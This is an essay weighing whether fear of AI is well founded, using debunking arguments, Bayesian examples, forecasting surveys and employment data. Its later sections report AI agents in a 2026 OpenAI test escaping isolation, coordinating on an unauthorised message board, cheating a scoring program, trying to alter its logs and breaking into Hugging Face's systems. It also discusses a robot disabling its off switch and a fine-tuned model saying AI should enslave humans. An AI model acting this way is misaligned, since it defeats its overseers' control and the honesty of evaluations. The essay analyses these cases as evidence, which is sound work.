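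People survive smaller disasters and can count them. Ćirković and colleagues note that researchers can estimate the danger from huge asteroids partly by studying smaller impacts, although it is unclear where the estimate should start. Researchers could study minor AI accidents in the same way, but they would first need a reason to think large failures have the same causes as small ones.

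## Whether explaining a fear discredits it

Critics who trace the fear of AI to human psychology argue that people who understand where their fear comes from should stop trusting it. This argument does not depend on a record of past false alarms. Whether people should stop trusting their fear depends on what caused it and what other reasons they have for it.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin while ignoring the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find a flaw in Marx's reasons to reject them. C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver to mock people who assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain how he came to be mistaken. A critic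 makes the same error if she traces the fear of AI to prehistoric encounters with strangers before showing that the fear is groundless.

The origin of a belief does sometimes bear on whether to hold it. Someone who chooses a belief by flipping a coin has no good reason to hold it, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Kahane calls such a cause "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth. Someone who learns that her belief has an off-track cause should give it up unless she has another reason for it.

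Many causes of belief are also good reasons. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Likewise, if an engineer fears an AI system because she has watched it ignore instructions, explaining where her fear came from makes it more credible.

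### What a debunking argument has to prove

A debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to show that the belief lacks support. Kahane gives its general form, which critics of the fear of AI could fill in like this:

1. People believe that AI is dangerous because they inherited a wariness of unfamiliar minds.
2. That wariness has no connection with whether AI is dangerous.
3. Therefore people are not justified in believing that AI is dangerous.

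For the first premise to hold, Kahane requires that the off-track cause leave no room for good reasons. After all, if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this does not count against relativity. Similarly, an inherited wariness might have made a researcher curious about AI risk, and she might then have found sound arguments that now sustain her belief. Or she might have found bad arguments and accepted them because she was already afraid. Her biography can't show which happened, so somebody has to check the arguments.

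The premise is more plausible for people who have a bad feeling about AI and have never considered an argument. But in experiments on perceived machine minds, describing a machine as independent raised people's ratings of harm only slightly, and the experiments could not show that the reaction was inherited.

The second premise also needs support. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes how debunkers contrast perception with ethics. Natural selection plausibly made eyesight fairly reliable, because animals that saw accurately did better. It had no similar way to make beliefs about right and wrong accurate, so on this view it would be a coincidence if they were.

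Fear of predators resembles eyesight in this respect. An impala's fear is biased, because most of the noises it runs from are harmless, but it is also informative, because the impala is more likely to run when there is a lion than when there isn't.

However, a fear that once warned people of lions or hostile strangers may not warn them of dangerous machines, just as a working smoke detector does not detect carbon monoxide. Whether inherited wariness is useful with AI depends on what triggers it. An almost human face probably has little to do with how much harm a machine can do. Great ability, unknown aims and a lack of human control could matter much more.

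### The argument in numbers

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous and wonders whether other people's fear should change her estimate. She can imagine 1,000 technologies like AI, 100 of them dangerous and 900 safe.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. If people come to fear 60% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones, they will fear 60 dangerous technologies and 540 safe ones. Of the 600 they fear, 10% are dangerous, the same share as in the full 1,000, so knowing that people fear a technology doesn't change the probability that it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability that people fear a dangerous technology divided by the probability that they fear a safe one, is 60%/60%, or 1.

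If people instead fear 90% of the dangerous technologies and still fear 60% of the safe ones, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. They will now fear 90 dangerous technologies and 540 safe ones, and 90 out of 630 is about 14%. The same answer comes from the general rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Her odds start at 1 to 9 and become 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of about 14%.

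| Dangerous technologies that people fear | Safe technologies that people fear | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 7% |

A successful debunking argument would bring her estimate from 14% back to 10%, but no lower, because losing a reason to believe in a danger does not give her a reason to believe in safety. To bring it to 7%, a critic would have to show that people fear safe technologies more often than dangerous ones. That is possible, if people notice strange machines and overlook dull hazards such as leaded petrol, but the critic would need separate evidence for it.

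Independent arguments also keep their force. Suppose the woman knows of a technical argument or test result that is four times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Together with a fear that has a ratio of 1.5, it raises her estimate from 10% to 40%. If she then learns that the fear is worthless as evidence, her estimate falls to about 31%. (Multiplying the two ratios is legitimate only if the fear is separate evidence. If people became afraid because they heard the technical argument, counting both would count the same evidence twice.)

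Debunking has a larger effect when someone relies on how many people are afraid. If ten people's fears were independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a probability of 10% to about 87%. If all ten merely share an inherited alarm, their agreement adds little to the evidence from one of them. Kahane quotes a similar point from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude undermines the claim that it must be justified because everyone has it, but otherwise has no bearing on whether it is justified.

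Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little. If a belief rests only on a gut feeling, and the person would have had that feeling whether or not the belief was true, they have no reason left to hold the belief. For the same reason, a poll showing that most people worry about AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, unless the respondents know something about the danger.

### When an irrelevant influence should worry someone

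Nearly every belief has some cause unrelated to its truth, such as where a person grew up. If all such causes discredited the beliefs they produced, hardly any belief would be credible. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to work out which of these causes people should worry about.

She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One woman decides the data overwhelmingly show that pets help, and buys her grandmother a puppy. The woman then learns that half the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread the data as strong support for pet therapy. She cannot find out which video she saw.

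The woman can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have seen the harmless video, because that reply relies on the belief that is now in doubt. The experimenter may also have been misled by hidden cues at some point, but that is only a possibility, which she can ignore, whereas the woman has a 50% chance of having been misled.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken. The reason has to be independent of the belief itself and of the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, which would require people to prove their own reliability before believing anything. White suspected that worries about irrelevant influences relied on a rule like this, and he objected that such a rule would lead people to doubt nearly everything.

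By Vavova's standard, the remark that evolution may have made people too afraid of AI resembles the experimenter's worry. It describes a possible error, and people could already have guessed that their instincts are imperfect. An experiment could show that such an error is probable. Researchers might randomly assign people to watch a robot film or a comedy, then give them all the same technical report on AI. If those who saw the robot film found weak evidence in the report much more convincing than the others did, anyone brought up on such films would have good reason to doubt their reading of similar reports.

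Vavova also discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction about language, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He had no reason to think Oxford was the better school. Vavova thinks he should therefore have become less confident in the distinction.

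Suppose an AI researcher joins a laboratory where almost everyone expects a catastrophe, and she comes to expect one too. She later learns that almost nobody expects one at an equally good laboratory where she nearly took a job. If she would have read the same papers there and not expected a catastrophe, she should be less confident in her forecast. For the same reason, a researcher at the other laboratory who doesn't expect a catastrophe should be less confident too.

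White thinks that in such cases the disagreement undermines the belief, and that the influence gives no further reason to doubt it. Vavova replies that everyone could share the same distortion, for example if a dictator had brainwashed them all, and the lack of dissent would then be no reassurance. Her reply matters for an inherited fear because if everyone inherited the same bias, no disagreement would reveal it.

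Many cases are less clear than the pet experiment. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* uses "gray cases" for those in which learning about an influence on a belief causes worry but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that people in such cases still have a reason to address the worry. A man who suspects that *The Terminator* shaped his view of AI need not drop the view, but he might go back to the arguments and see whether they still convince him.

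### Whether people project a drive for dominance

The best-known explanation of the fear of a machine takeover is that people project human ambition onto machines. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Steven Pinker's complaint that people who imagine such disasters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from elsewhere, so he sees no reason for a brilliant robot to want to depose its masters.

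The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar case in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that AI did not evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. The newsletter Turing Post, summarizing their article, adds that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence. The 2017 Quillette essay pointed out that pandas, sloths and baleen whales are far cleverer than wasps and centipedes but no more aggressive.

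These writers explain the fear by saying that people confuse intelligence with ambition. They also claim that machines will have no drive to dominate unless somebody builds one in. Only the claim about machines could justify worrying less, and only if such a drive is the main source of danger.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that a machine could be dangerous without any such drive. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not determine goals, and thinks almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. But he and Omohundro point out that the same steps are useful for many different goals, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess can win more games if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. It might therefore seek resources and resist a shutdown without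 any wish for power.

People often explain the danger of intelligent machines by comparing humans with gorillas, which are stronger than humans but live at their mercy because humans are cleverer. Boudry objects, in the version of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that natural selection shaped both species, and that an equally intelligent machine might "just idly sit there, doing nothing". His objection is fair if the danger comes from a wish to dominate. But people mostly harm gorillas by clearing forests and hunting for meat, and neither requires a wish to dominate them.

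The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the simplest version of the reply to LeCun and Zador during an online debate about their article. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that would stop the person from doing so. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and there is a 5% chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button, although it has no survival instinct and no dislike of the person.

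LeCun answered that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought designers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add new ones if it behaved badly.

In Russell's example, a penalty for pressing the button can work as a safeguard. If the designers subtract 0.1 for pressing it, the robot can expect 0.90 from pressing the button and 0.95 from leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, leaving the button alone is worth only 0.80, and the robot presses it. The robot presses the button whenever the chance of a shutdown is greater than the penalty. The penalty also covers only this one button, and designers may not think of every other way a clever machine could interfere.

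Pinker has also argued that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what its owners really meant. It probably would, but if goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker himself holds, the machine could understand its owners' wishes perfectly and still pursue something else.

A better reply from critics is that the example is artificial. Russell's robot has a single goal and calculates perfectly. As Melanie Mitchell remarks, people fetch coffee without trying to acquire all the world's resources, so an intelligent agent need not behave like the robot. Determining whether AI systems do requires evidence of how they behave in tests and in use, which Russell's arithmetic cannot provide.

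Evolution might still supply the drive if AI systems came to reproduce without supervision. Boudry's short answer to the title question of *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much", but he reports that three biologists and AI scholars warned of "Evolvable AI" in a paper disputing his and Simon Friederich's more reassuring view.

### Hanson and the fear of unfamiliar successors

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people fear advanced AI largely because they are partial to their own kind, and he asks them to see such machines as descendants. Even without AI, future generations would probably live and think in ways that people today would dislike, just as modern life would shock a medieval villager. Hanson asks why people who accept being replaced by strange human descendants should object so strongly to artificial ones.

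This partiality may well have evolved, since natural selection favours animals that help their relatives. Kahane discusses a related argument by the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter that evolution makes people care most about their own pain and death, whether or not they have any special reason to. A defender of Hanson could say the same about caring more for humans than for machines.

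Kahane warns that such arguments are hard to limit to the beliefs they target. If an evolutionary origin discredits the preference for humans, it may also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, or that it is good for any mind to flourish. A defender of Hanson needs some belief of this kind to think that a future full of artificial minds would be good.

A simpler reply is that many people fear that they or their children will be killed. Someone with no preference between Belgians and Brazilians would still object if one group exterminated the other. Human descendants usually replace their grandparents by outliving them. Artificial successors might also feel nothing, in which case nobody would enjoy the world they inherited.

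Hanson's argument works better against the fear of a slow, peaceful change in which artificial minds with lives of their own come to outnumber humans. A person who finds that prospect horrible might ask whether she would feel the same about equally strange human descendants. But the argument is about how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is. Hanson has separate reasons for doubting a sudden takeover, including his expectation that many firms and systems will advance together, with none getting far ahead.

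### Explaining the lack of fear

Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people may worry too little because they tend to ignore problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. A couple with a new baby and a thirty-year mortgage have good reason to hope that the next thirty years will be ordinary. If that hope keeps them calm, they would be just as calm if AI were dangerous.

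A critic who proves that fear is worthless as evidence, by showing that people fear dangerous and safe technologies at the same rate, has also proved that calm is worthless. If people fear 60% of each, they stay calm about 40 of the 100 dangerous technologies and 360 of the 900 safe ones. As with fear, 10% of the technologies that leave them calm are dangerous, which is the share the woman started with.

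Familiarity can calm people for good or bad reasons. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years has evidence about everyday harms, because she would have noticed many of them. She has much less evidence about a rare catastrophe, since her two years would probably have been uneventful either way. Similarly, a driver who never wears a seat belt may feel safe because she has never crashed.

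Commercial interest can produce both reassurance and alarm. Suppose a company would call its product safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it is dangerous. The company's assurance should then lower an estimated probability of danger only from 10% to about 9.5%. A warning from the same company would normally be more informative, because it could hurt sales. But if Andrew Ng is right that some companies use alarm to attract investors or burden competitors with regulation, those companies might issue a warning whether or not they believed it.

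These motives matter most to people who cannot check the claims for themselves. Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what people believe comes from the word of others. If a company's executive says only that his engineers have tested a model and found it safe, a customer has to consider whether the executive would say so even if it were not true. His motives matter much less if the company publishes the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

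### When both sides can claim the other is biased

In his blog essay *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander argues that people can find a bias to explain almost any opinion. Science fiction might bias people towards a moon colony, for example, and dislike of technology might bias them against one. Naming one of these biases does not show which is stronger. The same is true of AI, where one side can attribute fear to inherited alarm and the other can attribute a lack of fear to wishful thinking.

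People also tend to notice only the biases that work against them. Alexander describes a study in which supporters of Israel and of the Palestinians watched a video meant to be a neutral account of their conflict. Each group thought it favoured the other side. The same probably happens with AI, where people who think it is safe see alarmism everywhere and people who fear it see complacency.

It can even be unclear which of two people is more biased. Alexander imagines a teacher and a plumber debating a pay cut for teachers. The teacher has more at stake, but she also knows more about teaching. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may own shares in it, but she may also have used systems that outsiders have never seen. A critic can therefore dismiss her reassurances as self-interested but cite her worries as those of an insider.

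Alexander still thinks it is fair to point out a bias in a few cases, such as when the information is new and specific. It is useful to learn that a drug's manufacturer paid for the study of the drug, or that an AI company paid for the safety tests of its own model. The remark that humans evolved among dangerous strangers is not specific, because it applies to everyone, including the person who makes it.

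It is also fair to point out a bias when somebody has measured it, which nobody can yet do for fears of superintelligent machines, or when a less biased source is available, such as a laboratory that does not profit from the result.

Alexander thinks bias arguments are most valuable when people apply them to themselves. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for the best communist arguments. Someone who suspects that films taught her to fear AI could read the most careful arguments against that fear, and someone whose savings are in AI companies could read the most careful arguments for it.

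## Telling a superstition from a forecast

Each side of the argument about AI can accuse the other of bias, so it is more useful to ask how well people justify their fears. Five tests help with this, and they apply equally to people who are confident that AI is harmless.

### Five tests

A well-founded fear usually includes a mechanism, a series of steps by which the harm would happen. Other people can check each step. If people fear a factory because it is putting mercury in the bay and they eat the fish, an inspector can test the water and the fish. She wouldn't know what to look for if they said only that the factory would make them ill. Experience can sometimes take the place of a mechanism. Sailors had good evidence that lemon juice cured scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamin C, because they had seen it work, but nobody has that kind of experience with machines that do not exist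 yet.

People who fear intelligent machines should also be able to say what would count against that fear, and by when. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that many experts make predictions too vague to check. He tied each forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He may be right, but nobody can score his forecast because it has no number or date. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade has both.

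A third test is whether people change their minds as much as the results warrant. Someone who treats every outcome as confirmation fails this test. Setting a deadline for a prediction achieves little if people ignore it when it passes. Some religious groups that expected the world to end on a particular day chose a later day when it didn't.

Agreement about a fear is also much stronger evidence when people have independent grounds for it, as when a chemist, a doctor and a fisherman each find signs of mercury by a different method. Agreement adds little if everyone got the fear from the same film.

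Confidence and proposed action should match the strength of the evidence. A person with weak evidence can reasonably say that a disaster is possible and ask for an inspection. She needs much stronger evidence to call the disaster certain and propose closing every factory in the country.

### The crash of 1929

These tests measure how well someone supports a belief, and a badly supported belief can still come true. Roger Babson, an early American economic forecaster, thought he could apply Isaac Newton's ideas to the economy, so every boom would bring an equal and opposite slump. According to Harford, the method did not work especially well, but Babson prospered by heavily advertising his more successful forecasts. The most famous came in September 1929, the month before the stock market crashed. He told a conference that a crash was coming sooner or later, and added that he had said the same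 in each of the two previous years.

That same October, shortly before the crash, the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". He was disastrously wrong, although he could point to rising profits and better industrial methods. Some economists who later studied company earnings even concluded that prices had been reasonable.

Babson's success did not show that Newton's laws govern the economy, because anyone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. Fisher had better reasons for his forecast, but he later failed to revise his view and kept predicting a recovery while prices fell. To compare their methods, we would need to score many forecasts from each. If a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 10% chance each, about ten should happen.

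### A machine that wakes up hostile

In many films, a machine becomes conscious and turns on the people who made it. No mechanism connects the two events, since a conscious machine would not necessarily want to hurt anyone. People who fear this seldom say when it would happen or how anyone could tell that a machine had become conscious, so no observation can count against the fear. Many of them also learned it from the same few stories, which does not refute it but leaves them without independent grounds for it.

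There is better evidence for the related claim that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes told users, in conversations unrelated to code, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers can measure how often this happens and test ways to prevent it without assuming that the model has become conscious.

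### Mass unemployment

The fear of mass unemployment has a clear mechanism. Employers would use AI for work they now pay people to do, and the economy would create too few new jobs to replace the lost ones. The claim is easy to test if somebody chooses a number and a date, such as US unemployment above 15% in 2032. The number of people it covers also matters, since the Luddites were right to fear for their own trades, but the mass unemployment that people expected from automation in the 1960s didn't happen that decade.

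The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used these records up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

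Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The 19% is the gap between the two groups, since 89 is 19% less than 110, and not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. If the less exposed occupations had not grown, the gap would have been only about 11%. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, and little from people leaving or losing their jobs.

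Several details suggest that AI is partly responsible. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. Employment has fallen among young people in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well, and has risen among experienced people in work that relies on knowledge from practice. The gap also grew from 15% to 19% in about a year, well after interest rates had peaked, so higher rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

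Other details count against this explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of it AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% decline, and thought the pattern was probably not an early effect of AI.

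Some people have revised their views in public as these results arrived. After the first ADP results came out in 2025, Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that he was thinking of changing his mind again. Others have found they raised the alarm too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously read scans better within five years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, and Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. A forecast needs a date because almost anyone whose forecast fails can say the same.

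The evidence so far supports a forecast that AI will make some first jobs harder to get. It gives much less support to a forecast of mass unemployment, which would require losses among experienced workers and too few openings elsewhere. Neither condition had appeared in the payroll records by June 2026.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent trained to get results may find a way around a restriction that prevents it from getting them. Norbert Wiener described this problem in 1960, and the boat-racing program that scored points by driving in circles was a harmless example.

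A serious example followed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and tried to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

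METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices, over a total of six days, by two people from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, had been using a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, says in the same paper that the agents worked out how to cheat on the whole test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to alter its logs.

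About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the attack's main apparent purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were searching for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both accounts describe agents trying to do well on a test, and neither describes hostility to people.

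The number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so their behaviour is closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions to break the rules. OpenAI had also asked the agents to hack, and few employers would ask for that. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

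But before the attack, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (of the models' goals) as much as of security. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

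The prediction that capable agents will sometimes act outside their authorization has therefore come true. How often they will do so in ordinary work is still uncertain. Companies could answer this by publishing the number of violations per thousand tasks and having outsiders check it. If the rate stayed near zero as agents became more capable, that would count against the fear.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Suppose someone thinks that extinction would require agents that act without permission, people who fail to stop them, and harm that continues until nobody is left. She gives the first a 50% chance, the second a 10% chance if the first happens, and the third a 10% chance if both happen. Her estimate of extinction is then

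0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If the incident convinces her that agents do act without permission, the first figure rises to 100% and her estimate to 1%. Her estimate cannot rise further unless she also raises one of the other figures. The warnings that OpenAI missed give her some reason to raise the second. The agents' pursuit of a test score does not show that they could or would kill everyone, so she has little reason to raise the third.

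One of the investigators did not find this reassuring and, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. If later systems hide their behaviour better, the next failure might be harder to notice. That is a reason to monitor agents closely now, but one breach in a test cannot confirm a prediction about future systems.

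### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

People who forecast a catastrophe from AI usually name mechanisms, such as engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI makes worse, and AI systems that nobody can control. Parts of these mechanisms already exist, but nobody has seen a complete one.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, for its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article gives the median answers of both groups. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the forecasts by AI models that the institute also began publishing in September.

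| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Four AI models (median) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Estimates of extinction would be lower than these. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares that with a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If the ratio between the two were the same in 2026, the superforecasters' 2.4% would imply about a 0.4% chance of extinction. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at 3%.

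Experts therefore consider a catastrophe two to three times as likely as superforecasters do, and they considered extinction about eight times as likely. This may be because they know more about AI, or because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. The experts' estimates also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

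Both groups expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The general public was less worried and gave 35%.

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their views were independent. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meet-up of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI models are not independent either, since their makers train them on similar collections of human writing. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this extends to unusual ones.

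### How earlier forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

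This gives little support to the experts' view of extinction, because the same experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Experts may expect fast change in every field, and AI happened to change fast. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Forecasters' short-term accuracy was also unrelated to their views on extinction.

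Some warnings about AI came too early. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Later models can do much more of what OpenAI feared, and the institute's panel expects AI-enabled deception to be a main cause of future losses from cybercrime.

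Panel members do revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, over the nine months to spring 2026, both groups raised their estimates of AI's importance, and that superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs more.

They change their minds much less about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring 22 people who disagreed closer to agreement. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much after long discussion. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer, but the best one they found would close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups do badly on the test of revision,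 because almost nothing that happens soon could change their minds.

Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and another gives it 0.5%. The first then gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99.5%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If people are still alive in 2037, someone who trusted the two equally in 2026 should be about 52.5% confident in the second. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Tetlock and his colleagues therefore also ask about smaller losses of life and money, which people would survive and could measure.

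### The four claims compared

| Test | A machine turns hostile on waking | AI causes mass unemployment | Agents act outside their authorization | AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a mechanism | No | Yes | Yes, and people have seen it happen | Yes, but people have seen only parts of it |
| Says what would count against it, and by when | No | Only if somebody gives a number and a date | Yes, a low rate of violations | Only partly, through smaller events |
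| Holders revise | Seldom | Some do, in public | Yes, OpenAI changed its safeguards | Very little |
| Independent grounds | Few, mostly shared stories | Yes, payroll and government data | Yes, several companies and outside investigators | Weak, since many experts share ideas and contacts |
| Confidence and action fit the evidence | No | Yes for some young workers, no for the whole workforce | Yes, for tighter controls | Yes for a small risk, no for near certainty |
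| Result | Superstition | Forecast without much support yet | Forecast that has come true in tests | Forecast that is hard to score |

The results apply to the usual form of each claim. An engineer who fears unauthorized agents only because of a film is still superstitious, even though such agents exist.

### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still think the fear is badly exaggerated. OpenAI told its models to hack, weakened their safeguards and failed to isolate them properly, so the result resembles a laboratory accident more than a rebellion. The gap in young people's employment may have other causes. A small estimate of extinction risk may be a guess, even though it is expressed as a percentage.

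*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* gives the strongest version of this last point. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence, and the number would add nothing to it. Most probabilities that governments use come from a tested method, such as counting past floods, and people assume that extinction estimates do too. The essay argues that no such method exists for AI, so the figures make vague fears look precise. It adds that a government should not restrict people's freedom on grounds it cannot explain to them.

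Other evidence supports this view. When researchers changed the wording of a question, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Specialists also disagree widely. In a December 2024 survey cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly extreme loss of human power at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions vary this much because people are clueless, so we can learn little about the world from them.

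Paying attention to the wrong danger can also do harm. Harford points out that fear of AI can distract people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

These arguments are a good reason to distrust any exact figure but a weaker reason to feel safe, because if nobody has a reliable method, an estimate of 0.1% is as unsupported as one of 10%. The essay's two writers do not reject forecasting in general, and one of them advises the institute's expert panel. Their objection matters less for unauthorized agents and young people's jobs, where researchers can count what has happened.

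### Believing in a danger and guarding against it

Someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe should at least think it more likely than not. None of the medians from the institute's panel is near 50%. But a precaution can be worthwhile at a much lower probability, because the probability only has to exceed C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it would prevent.

A tenth of the world's population is about 820 million people. If the chance of losing them by 2030 is 0.1%, as the median superforecaster thinks, the expected loss is about 820,000 lives. At the experts' 0.3%, it is about 2.5 million. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save 82,000 or 250,000 lives on average. People who accept either estimate could therefore support the same precaution while agreeing that a catastrophe by 2030 is very unlikely.

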